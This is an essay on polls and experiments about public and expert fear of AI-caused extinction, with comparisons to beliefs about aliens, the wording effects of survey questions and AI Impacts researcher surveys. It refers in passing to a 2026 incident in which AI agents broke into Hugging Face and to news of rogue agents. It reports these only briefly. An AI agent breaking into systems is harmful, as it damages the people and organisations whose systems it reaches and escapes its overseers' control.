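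In two polls a few days apart, YouGov asked adults nearly the same question about whether AI might cause human extinction, and 46 per cent were concerned each time. In the first poll, of 20,810 adults, the question followed one that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", and critics suspected that this had frightened people into saying yes. For the second poll, YouGov therefore moved that question later, listed AI among other possible causes of extinction, and first let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10 per cent did.

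The company also tested the wording of a question about pausing some AI development for six months, giving each person one of three versions at random. Support was 57 per cent with a plain version, 61 per cent with one that cited the technology leaders who wanted a pause, and 60 per cent with one that also gave their critics' arguments. With only about 330 people in each group, these differences could easily be chance. Yet the version citing the leaders had drawn 69 per cent support in the earlier poll, so the surrounding questions or the few days between polls may have affected the answers more than the wording did.

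### More worried about the parts than the whole

YouGov first asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, without naming a cause, and only 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned. When it then asked about nuclear weapons ending the human race, 66 per cent said they were concerned.

Extinction by nuclear weapons is a kind of extinction, so at least 23 per cent of the sample gave answers that don't fit together. The real share must be higher. Only 17 per cent were unconcerned about all nine causes, which means that 83 per cent were concerned about at least one:

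83 − 43 = 40.

So at least 40 per cent of the sample worried about a specific way humanity could end, even though they had not said a few minutes earlier that they worried about the end of humanity.

YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake that most students made about Linda the bank teller. The two are similar, but concern is not a probability, and people answered the general question first. Some of them may not have been thinking about nuclear war until the list reminded them of it. In that case, neither figure is the true level of concern, because the 43 per cent was measured before people saw the list of nine threats and the 83 per cent just after.

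The problem would not have been visible in the AI figures alone, because the difference between 46 and 43 per cent is within the poll's margin of error of about 3 points.

### Fear of AI in the autumn of 2026

September 2026 was an unusual month to ask about AI because the Hugging Face break-in was still in the news, an Anthropic researcher had just resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for slower development. Politico commissioned a poll that began the day after the essay appeared, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describe two more polls from the following week, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out at the end of the month. The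 Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | US adults | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 | They worry that AI will act on its own to harm people | Most |
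| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 | AI companies have not done enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | National sample | They are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | There is a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |

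The polls' questions set very different thresholds, so these figures do not form a trend. If they did, fear of extinction by AI would have climbed from 46 per cent in 2023 to 73 per cent in September 2026, then fallen by more than half in about two weeks. Quinnipiac asked about systems that "could potentially" threaten survival, and a person who puts the chance at one in a thousand can still be concerned about that. The ABC poll counted only people who thought the risk was high. In the Politico poll, 17 per cent chose "almost certain" and another 20 per cent chose a significant risk, for a total of 37 per cent, which is close to the ABC figure.

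Matching percentages can also mislead. The two results of 73 per cent in the table concern different things, and in the ABC poll, 73 per cent of Americans also saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computers.

News reports made the answers stronger than they were. According to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, Politico summarised its result as 63 per cent saying that AI "could destroy humanity one day". Landymore's (2026) headline, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, went further, but 26 of the 63 points came from people who called the risk moderate, and a person can think that without being terrified. Reports also differ on the most extreme answer. Landymore says that 17 per cent are almost certain that AI could destroy humanity, whereas The Blaze says they believe it "will almost certainly destroy humanity", which is a prediction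 rather than a claim about what is possible.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers to the same question over time. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61 per cent for liberals and was 44 per cent for conservatives. Films about robots and progress in AI don't explain the gap by themselves, because both groups presumably watch the films and both lived through the same progress. People may be following politicians they trust. President Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence. This is only a guess, because a poll doesn't show why anyone changed their mind.

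Other polls also find a gap between the parties' supporters, but its size depends on the question. In the ABC poll, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans say the risks of AI in general are very serious. Politico found a gap of only about ten points between Kamala Harris's and Donald Trump's 2024 voters, and equal shares of the two groups gave the most extreme answer.

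Opinion on AI's everyday effects has moved less. Quinnipiac University found in September that 53 per cent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, close to its March result. The break-in at Hugging Face and the warnings that followed happened between the two polls.

### The harms people have in mind

Polls have found more worry about people misusing AI than about machines rebelling, which we might not expect if films had shaped people's fears. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News found the same order when it asked about the two dangers separately. In the ABC poll, extinction ranked below every other risk that The Pulse of NH lists. Besides hacking, those risks included AI eliminating many jobs, which 65 per cent saw as a high risk,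 people losing the ability to make decisions without AI (62 per cent) and AI increasing inequality (54 per cent).

Chapman University has surveyed Americans' fears every year since 2014 and asked specifically about AI for the first time in 2026. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that the researchers questioned 1,221 adults online between 7 and 21 April. About 52 per cent were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process, making this the third most common fear after corrupt officials (61 per cent) and American involvement in another world war (58 per cent). Harm to the economy from AI came seventh. Among people who used AI at least weekly, 46 per cent feared its effect on politics, compared with 55 per cent of people who never used it. YouGov found the reverse pattern in 2023 when it asked about extinction. Using AI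 does not seem to make people consistently more or less afraid of it.

These answers are evidence against the idea that the public thinks about AI mainly through *The Terminator*. The film may still have some influence, since a third of Americans saw a high risk of extinction, and people can fear both fraudsters and robots.

### Believing in aliens without fearing them

Answers to questions about aliens depend just as much on wording. Axios' *65% of Americans believe in aliens, new poll finds* (2021) gives the results of a Pew Research Center survey of 10,417 adults in June 2021. YouGov surveyed 1,114 adult citizens online from 4 to 9 November 2025. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone from 1 to 19 July 2026 and also lists its earlier results.

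| Poll | Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2021 | UFOs reported by military personnel are likely evidence of intelligent alien life | 51% |
| Gallup, July 2021 | Some UFOs have been alien spacecraft | 41% |
| YouGov, November 2025 | UFOs are probably alien ships or life forms | 30% |
| YouGov, November 2025 | Aliens have definitely or probably visited Earth | 47% |
| Gallup, July 2026 | Some UFOs have been alien spacecraft | 37% |

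The two YouGov results come from the same people in the same week. A person who thinks most UFOs are balloons but a few have been alien craft would reject the first statement and accept the second. Mentioning military witnesses, as Pew did, probably makes a sighting sound more credible.

Gallup repeated the question, so its figures can show a trend. The drop from 41 to 37 per cent could be chance, since the latest poll alone has a margin of error of 4 points. The change between 2019 and 2021 was clearer: the share who thought that human activity or natural phenomena could explain every sighting fell from 60 to 50 per cent. That share was 49 per cent in 2026, and Gallup's article *Americans Still Skeptical That UFOs Are Aliens* (Brenan, 2026) emphasises that more Americans still preferred an earthly explanation.

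These polls measure belief and perceived threat, not fear. *Most Don’t View UFOs as a Threat to U.S. National Security* (People's Pundit Daily, 2019) reported that in June 2019, 12 per cent of Americans considered UFOs a threat to national security, 61 per cent did not and 27 per cent were unsure. Two months later, Gallup found that 33 per cent thought some UFOs were alien craft. Even if everyone who saw a threat also believed in alien craft, most believers would not have considered UFOs a threat.

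CBS News asked more directly about feelings when it polled 2,023 adults from 2 to 4 June 2026. *Ankete göre, ABD'lilerin büyük çoğunluğu hükümetin UFO'lar hakkında bilgi sakladığını düşünüyor* (Delialioğlu, 2026) reports that 63 per cent thought intelligent life exists on other planets and 21 per cent thought it had already made contact with us. People could choose several words to describe how they would feel about meeting aliens on Earth. Audacy reports that 67 per cent chose curious, 47 per cent nervous, 32 per cent excited, 31 per cent scared, 21 per cent vulnerable and 14 per cent calm. However, the question was about a meeting, which is much less threatening than the "invasion" in YouGov's 2023 list.

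The clearest evidence that belief in aliens and fear of them are separate comes from YouGov's 2025 survey. Overall, 29 per cent of people expected a visit by aliens to affect civilization badly, and 14 per cent expected it to do good. Among people who thought aliens had already visited, 22 per cent expected a bad effect, compared with 43 per cent of those who thought they had not. Believers may reason that the earlier visits did no harm, or people who find aliens appealing may be more willing to believe in them. In either case, belief in aliens could rise without fear of them rising too.

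Some of the harms people expected did not involve an attack. In the same survey, 55 per cent thought aliens would probably bring new diseases, and 43 per cent thought they would probably hurt or kill people by accident. The same share, 43 per cent, thought aliens would probably come in peace. In Chapman's 2026 survey, 18.8 per cent were concerned about social unrest if someone proved that aliens exist, according to the Bengali-language magazine Kishor Alo (2026).

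Some pollsters ask people what has changed their beliefs, which is a poor way to find out. In a CBS News (2026) poll, three in ten people said that the first UFO files had strengthened their belief in alien visits, 14 per cent said the files had weakened it, and 57 per cent said they had made no difference. But Gallup's poll the following month found that belief in alien craft was no higher than in 2021. Columbia Gorge News (2026) reported another survey in July, by Talker Research, in which 54 per cent of 2,000 people thought films and television had made Americans more likely to believe in intelligent aliens. That shows how popular the theory is, but the respondents were mostly guessing about what had influenced other people.

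### What people name without a prompt

All the figures so far come from prompted questions, which name a threat and ask about it. Unprompted questions let people name threats themselves. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, which wants the public to know more about the danger from AI, has asked people to "list three events, in order of probability" that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years.

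The surveys count a person as aware of the danger if any of their three answers is AI or something similar. "Robots" and "computers" count, but "technology" doesn't. Each survey recruits 300 American adults fluent in English through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

| Survey | Named AI among three causes |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
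| December 2025 | 24% |
| Latest, after the summer of 2026 | 34% |

In April 2023, 12 per cent of people named AI unprompted in the Observatory's survey, while 46 per cent told YouGov they were concerned about it. Many of the 46 per cent presumably worried about AI only when someone mentioned it. But the gap exaggerates how many, because the Observatory allows only three answers. AI ranked fifth in YouGov's list, so someone worried about it could have used all three on nuclear weapons, a pandemic and climate change.

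The unprompted question can also overstate concern. Respondents must give three answers even if they think extinction is practically impossible, so putting AI third is little evidence of alarm. The Observatory itself doesn't consider the 34 per cent figure very meaningful, because some participants don't take the questions seriously and some contradict themselves.

The Observatory is more confident about the increase, with good reason. If each survey had 300 participants, the rise from 24 to 34 per cent is unlikely to be chance, though the earlier rise from 12 to 15 per cent could be. But people on Prolific spend a lot of time online and may hear about AI sooner than most, so the same increase may not have happened across the country. The Observatory suspects that faster progress in AI and a summer of news about rogue agents caused the increase. Both came at the same time, so a poll can't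 separate their effects. The question did not mention AI, so people were not just agreeing with a pollster's suggestion.

### What a stated concern leaves out

People's concern about a threat can differ from how likely they think it is. In the 2023 YouGov poll, 62 per cent thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42 per cent were concerned about it. Some may have thought it would happen long after their deaths, and others may have seen no point in worrying about God's decisions. Eighteen per cent thought human extinction was at least somewhat likely within ten years, and 51 per cent within a thousand, so those who call extinction likely when no deadline is given will include many who see no danger in their own lifetimes. To learn how likely people think a threat is, researchers have to ask for a numerical probability by a set date, as some do when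 they put the same questions to experts and the public.

Few voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction treat it as a top political issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument, a political magazine, ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. One-quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2 per cent who thought extinction was likely and put AI in their top two, so roughly one in fourteen of those who thought it likely considered AI a top issue, hardly more than the share among all voters.

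Voters may still care about the risk of extinction but doubt that any politician can do much about it, or they may be struggling to pay this month's rent. Many of the 27 per cent may also not have meant "likely" as a forecaster would. People who truly expected extinction would presumably act differently from everyone else, but on this measure the 27 per cent barely differ.

Polls provide the least information about what people would give up. Quinnipiac found 86 per cent support for making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and The Straits Times reports that 73 per cent thought safe development more important than staying ahead of other countries. Both questions involved a vague sacrifice that might fall on somebody else, and neither mentioned a specific one such as higher taxes or waiting five more years for a new cancer drug. CBS News found that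 very few people wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most wanted the United States to develop it faster than China and expected it to help medicine.

Jain thinks the danger remains theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives. He thinks opinion could then change quickly, as he says it did on abortion after the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade in 2022. His poll ended about five weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Asking the same two questions again would show whether a real incident has moved AI up voters' lists or only made more of them say they are worried.

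## Experiments on whether stories change judgements of risk

Polls and counts of headlines don't show whether stories make people afraid. Experimenters can test this by choosing at random who sees which story. If the groups are large, they should be alike in everything else, so the story probably explains any difference in their answers.

### Five headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi ran the largest test, which consisted of three experiments conducted through Prolific between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and measures in advance so that they could not later pick whichever comparison they liked best.

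The researchers took real headlines and their opening lines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that the prose would be similar across groups. One group saw five items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a second saw five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third saw five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none.

In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, a measure they call capability. In the second, they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In the third, they asked all of these questions. The table gives the effect of the catastrophe headlines.

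| What people judged | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause catastrophe | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause catastrophe | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause catastrophe | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause present harms | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
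| Capability to cause present harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as a sign of a real effect. But Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and if all of them were false, three or four would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance. The adjusted P values correct for this.

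The headlines made people think AI slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The rise of 0.28 is 7 per cent of the scale's range. This measure was also the vaguest of the three. Someone could give a higher answer after learning that AI can do more than they had thought, without considering extinction any more likely.

There is little sign that fear of catastrophe reduced other worries. Ratings of present harms rose in six of the seven comparisons, though clearly in only one. Even people who had just read about the end of humanity thought AI more likely to cause present harms than catastrophic ones.

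Participants also rated the impact of a catastrophe, if it happened, about the same as that of present harms. This looks like the insensitivity to numbers that Desvousges found when he asked people about drowning birds. But the rating scale may be part of the reason, because someone who gives widespread job losses a ten can't rate human extinction any higher.

### The result that pointed the other way

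In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. The distraction hypothesis predicts this drop, since it holds that attention to AI catastrophe reduces concern about the harm AI is already doing. The adjusted P value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but the evidence is almost as strong as it would be at 0.049 and should be treated much the same.

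A better reason for doubt is that the third experiment did not reproduce the fall. It was larger, and each person rated every harm instead of one chosen at random. It found a rise of 0.11. The unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 either way, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect among Americans is therefore still possible, but one of 0.42 is unlikely. Half the people in the second experiment were British, so the effect may differ between the two countries.

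Hoes says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems. I would go no further than this modest conclusion, and there are reasons to draw a weaker one.

People can rate every danger highly on a questionnaire, but their attention in ordinary life is limited, so ratings are a weak test of distraction. The participants also read the headlines once and answered straight away, two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on funding and regulation.

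### Longer warnings

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked people for their views before and after they read excerpts from three published articles about severe dangers from AI. They kept the answers of 97 people who passed a reading test.

After reading the articles, these readers saw AI's effect on society as much less positive. Their answers were about 147,000 times more probable if their views had changed than if they had not. They also lost some confidence that testing can make AI safe, but some of that drop may come from the questions, because the second survey used different ones on that topic and everyone got the two sets in the same order. The questions about humans losing control of AI had the same weakness, and the answers did not clearly show whether readers had become more afraid of this.

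In *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, Georgiadis, who works for the Existential Risk Observatory, asked ten groups of 50 people to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century. Their average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent after they read an article or watched a video. Videos had more effect than articles.

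Georgiadis also reports that awareness rose in 40 per cent of people on average, meaning that they added AI to a list of likely causes of extinction or moved it higher. This figure is less useful than the average probability, because she counted people who moved AI down the list as showing no effect. If some people simply gave different answers the second time, the upward changes would count as increased awareness and the downward ones would not offset them. The average probability includes changes in both directions, but she had no control group, so nobody knows how much it would have risen if people had just answered twice.

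In a second study by the Observatory, *AI X-risk in the News*, median concern rose by more than 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10 after people saw an item from The Economist. This shift of over a quarter of the scale was much bigger than the change in the probabilities in Georgiadis's study. People's concern may be easier to change than their numerical estimates, though the two studies used different people and different material.

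### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, then spent about 35 minutes answering questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares (2026) themselves reported the audience's views before and after the event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

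People chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median moved from 40–60 per cent to 60–80 per cent, which makes the change look larger than it was, since 61 per cent of people chose the same range both times.

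| How much people had heard of the argument before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

About 180 people attended, but only 89 could be matched across both surveys. They had all chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title, and their average estimate of the risk was already about 50% before Soares spoke. We therefore can't infer the public's views from their estimates.

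Self-selection also limits what we can learn from the change. People who find the idea ridiculous probably did not attend, and they might have reacted to the talk with more ridicule. Of those who answered the first survey, 40 did not complete the second or could not be matched to it, and some may have skipped it because they disliked the talk. Those who stayed may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous.

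The differences between participants are more informative. Newcomers to the argument changed their risk estimates most, and people who knew it well hardly changed theirs. This could be because those people had already taken the argument into account, or because newcomers were easier to mislead. The apparent fall in experts' estimates comes from two people.

### Killer robots and films

All of this material was journalism or argument, but critics mostly complain about films. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction affects opinions of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person making the decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using films to scare the public.

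Young and Carpenter describe their experiment on Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for general readers. They questioned a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" did not increase opposition to them. Half the participants first said which science fiction films and series they had seen, which should have brought these to mind. This had no significant effect on the sample as a whole either.

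People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. Only the order of the questions was random, so fans' greater opposition could come from other ways in which they may differ from other people. Drezner cites Young and Carpenter to support the idea that fictional images prime an audience to interpret events in a particular way, but their experiment supports this only for devoted fans.

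Reasons seem to affect support for autonomous weapons more than labels do. The political scientist Michael Horowitz writes in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that support rose in his own experiment when he presented the weapons as more necessary.

In the main part of their experiment, Hou and colleagues also found that vocabulary mattered little. They gave 718 people neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some versions described the systems in human terms, such as "think", and others described them as mechanisms. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured little or no difference between the versions on 12 of 13 measures and was unclear on the other.

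Describing a machine as more like a mind did not make readers more wary, which is weak evidence against the idea that people evolved to be wary of any unknown mind. But the articles were about familiar products and did not describe them as either dangerous or safe.

The psychologist Markus Appel and his colleagues showed some people a whole film with a humanoid robot in a main role, and showed others a control film. Those who saw the robot film came away with a clearer understanding of humanoid robots, which was associated with a stronger mental link between such robots and themselves. Slovic's work suggests that a more familiar robot might be less frightening. Yudkowsky might answer that these people understood only a robot that a screenwriter had invented.

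Stories can also widen the range of dangers people think of. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), researchers asked people to name possible harms and sorted the answers into 17 types. The control group concentrated on a few types, mainly damage to health, loss of services and invasion of privacy. People who read stories named a wider mix, and those who also discussed them named the widest, including political harms that nobody in the other groups mentioned.

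The researchers measured the spread with Shannon entropy, which is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in each type. It was 2.3 for the control group, 2.9 for readers and 3.7 for those who also discussed the stories. These values are what we would get from answers spread evenly over about 5, 8 and 13 types. Yudkowsky worried that a story fixes people's attention on one arbitrary possibility, and here stories did the opposite. They were about hospitals and clinics, however, and a reader of several varied stories is in a different position from somebody who has seen *The Terminator* four times.

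### Which warnings people would act on

A frightening message may not lead people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which warnings about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling.

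Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction came last, behind those about inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. According to the study's summary, extinction did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method forces people to choose, so it tests priorities more strictly than ratings do. But it only compares the messages with one another, so extinction could come last even if every message made people more willing to act. The participants also judged how compelling the messages were without having to sign anything. Three messages are a small sample of a theme, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled the mental health score well below the scores of the theme's other two messages.

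Trippenbach and colleagues say the message about extinction had a weak effect because people are reluctant to think about death and find it hard to relate to events outside their experience. Both explanations are plausible, but the test did not distinguish them from the simpler one that people thought extinction unlikely. The result is still evidence against the idea that talk of extinction easily captures public concern. It also fits the poll by The Argument, in which few voters who thought extinction likely treated AI as a top issue.

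### News of alien life

In 1953 the Robertson panel feared that reports of flying saucers might lead to mass hysteria. Kwon, Bercovici and colleagues (2018), in *How Will We React to the Discovery of Extraterrestrial Life?*, tested responses to much milder news. They asked about 500 Americans to imagine that scientists had just discovered microbes beyond Earth, and to write down how they would react and how humanity would.

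A computer program then counted emotional words. When people described their own reactions, 5.1 per cent of the words were positive and 1.3 per cent negative, compared with 3.8 and 3.0 per cent when they described humanity's. People evidently expected others to take the news less well than they would, and officials who plan for hysteria may be making the same assumption.

Another 256 people read a real newspaper story from the time of a 1996 claim that a meteorite from Mars contained fossil microbes. Their responses were also more positive than negative, by a wider margin than responses to a story about scientists creating synthetic life.

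People also rated how far they agreed that they would be concerned about risks and excited about rewards. The average was 4.0 for risks and 2.5 for rewards. Kwon and colleagues describe a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 7 (strong disagreement), so these averages should mean that people agreed more strongly with the statements about rewards. Yet they conclude that people saw more risk than reward, so either the description of the scale or the conclusion is wrong.

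More importantly, a fossil microbe in a meteorite has no intentions and cannot attack anyone, so a cheerful response to it is very weak evidence about fear of hostile aliens. Michael Varnum, one of the researchers, later analysed news coverage of the idea that 'Oumuamua, an object from outside the solar system, might be a spaceship. In results that were then unpublished, he again found more positive than negative emotion, according to ASU News' *The future of humans' relationship with space and alien life* (2018). However, the object was already leaving the solar system when journalists wrote that coverage.

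A follow-up did ask about intelligent life. *Earth to aliens* (Seckel, 2019) reports preliminary results from about 2,000 people in Britain, Australia, Canada, Mexico and Spain. Their reactions were almost all positive, though the British respondents thought contact with intelligent aliens somewhat risky. Respondents were imagining the discovery of aliens, which is very different from an alien fleet arriving in orbit.

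Television can change whether people believe aliens have visited Earth. Purdue News' *Purdue researcher* (1997) describes an experiment by Glenn Sparks, a communication researcher, with two segments of the CBS programme *48 Hours*. In one, people said they had seen aliens dragged from a crashed saucer in 1947, and nobody contradicted them. In the other, scientists explained that a supposed UFO on film was probably an ordinary jet. Belief in UFOs rose by nearly 2.5 points among those who saw the first segment and fell by more than 3.5 among those who saw the second. The segments covered different incidents, so the scientists may not explain the whole difference. Still, belief rose or fell depending on the segment's content, which is evidence against the idea that any mention of aliens increases belief in them.

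### Small shifts and unknown lifetimes

The measured shifts in judgements of AI catastrophe are surprisingly similar: 7 per cent of the scale in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, 6.8 percentage points in Georgiadis's study and 6.4 points in the Harvard study. The similarity is partly luck, because the scales differ and only the first study had a control group. But none of the studies suggests that a single warning terrifies a calm person. The shifts were upward, as expected from material that mostly argued that the danger was real, and some of them may reflect learning.

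None of these studies of AI warnings included a follow-up weeks later to check whether the effect had lasted. Georgiadis cites earlier research in which about half of such an effect persisted. If that held for her participants, an increase of 6.8 points would shrink to 3.4.

The control groups had already been exposed to stories about hostile AI, since by 2024 most adults had seen films about murderous machines and a year or more of alarming headlines. Hoes and Gilardi therefore measured only the effect of five more headlines. A small effect could mean that such stories have little influence, or that they had most of their influence years earlier. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, an American study with data from 2025, likewise leaves to future research whether the link between media exposure and negative views of AI is causal.

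These experiments also don't test whether films make people dismiss a real danger, as Hawking and his co-authors feared. Researchers could show one group a film about a robot uprising and another an unrelated film, then give both the same sober account of a real incident, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. If the first group found the account less believable, the film would have made people less alert to a real danger. The researchers would need to ask participants for the probability of a specified event by a fixed date, and ask again a month later.

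## What experts estimate, and how far the public differs

To show that a film or a headline has made people too afraid, a critic needs an estimate of how much fear would be about right. For AI, most writers take this from a survey of researchers. They usually quote a 5 per cent, or more recently 10 per cent, chance that AI will destroy or permanently disempower humanity. Both numbers come from AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, California, that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016.

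### From 5 per cent to 10

In October 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. It asked roughly half of the respondents how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Kestin and Soares report a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

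The question has no deadline, and it covers outcomes other than extinction, such as a world in which everyone is alive but machines hold power permanently. The researchers' 5 per cent estimate is therefore not the chance that AI kills everyone, though newspapers often present it that way.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business site, describes them in detail in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the same question was now 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent.

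The median doubled while the mean rose by only about two points. Researchers tend to answer in round numbers such as 1, 5 and 10, so the median can jump when a few people change their minds. Across all versions of the question in 2024, 51 per cent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. If two in a hundred had said 5 instead, the median would have been below 10 per cent. In 2023, according to AI Impacts, between a third and a half gave 10 per cent or more, depending on the wording. Opinion probably shifted towards concern, but by much less than the doubled median suggests.

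The estimates have also not risen steadily. In the 2016 survey, the median estimate of the chance that very advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect was already 5 per cent. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which surveyed 296 researchers who had presented at two of the main conferences, found a median of 2 per cent for a similar question.

The latest of these answers came nineteen months before the break-in at Hugging Face, so they can't show whether that incident changed researchers' minds.

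### How the wording moves the answer

AI Impacts gave each researcher in 2023 one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random.

| What might cause extinction or similar disempowerment | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Humans' inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

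AI advances could cause a catastrophe through loss of control, but also in other ways, such as deliberate misuse. Of the two questions without a deadline, the one about loss of control should therefore have drawn lower estimates, but it drew higher ones. Tversky and Kahneman's students made the same mistake about the flood and the earthquake. Naming a cause seems to have made the disaster easier to believe, even for AI researchers.

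The survey contains a larger inconsistency about dates. AI Impacts asked when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the latest one. But when the group asked when every occupation could be automated, the latest answer was 2098, which is 56 years later. A machine that does every task better than people ought to be able to do every job. Portfolio says that the researchers do not fully understand the gap, though different definitions may explain part of it.

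The format of the answer can affect survey results even more than the wording of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make better predictions, asked members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. When people could write any percentage, the typical answer was a few per cent. When they answered in odds, next to examples of very rare events such as being killed by lightning, it fell to one in tens of millions. The examples may have lowered people's answers, so the smaller figure isn't necessarily closer to what they believed. Still, if the format can change the answer by a factor of several hundred thousand, this kind of survey is a poor way to learn how large ordinary people think the risk is.

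Researchers are more used to probabilities than the public, but critics suspect that some of them also write "5 per cent" when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". That description could equally well fit a probability of one in a thousand.

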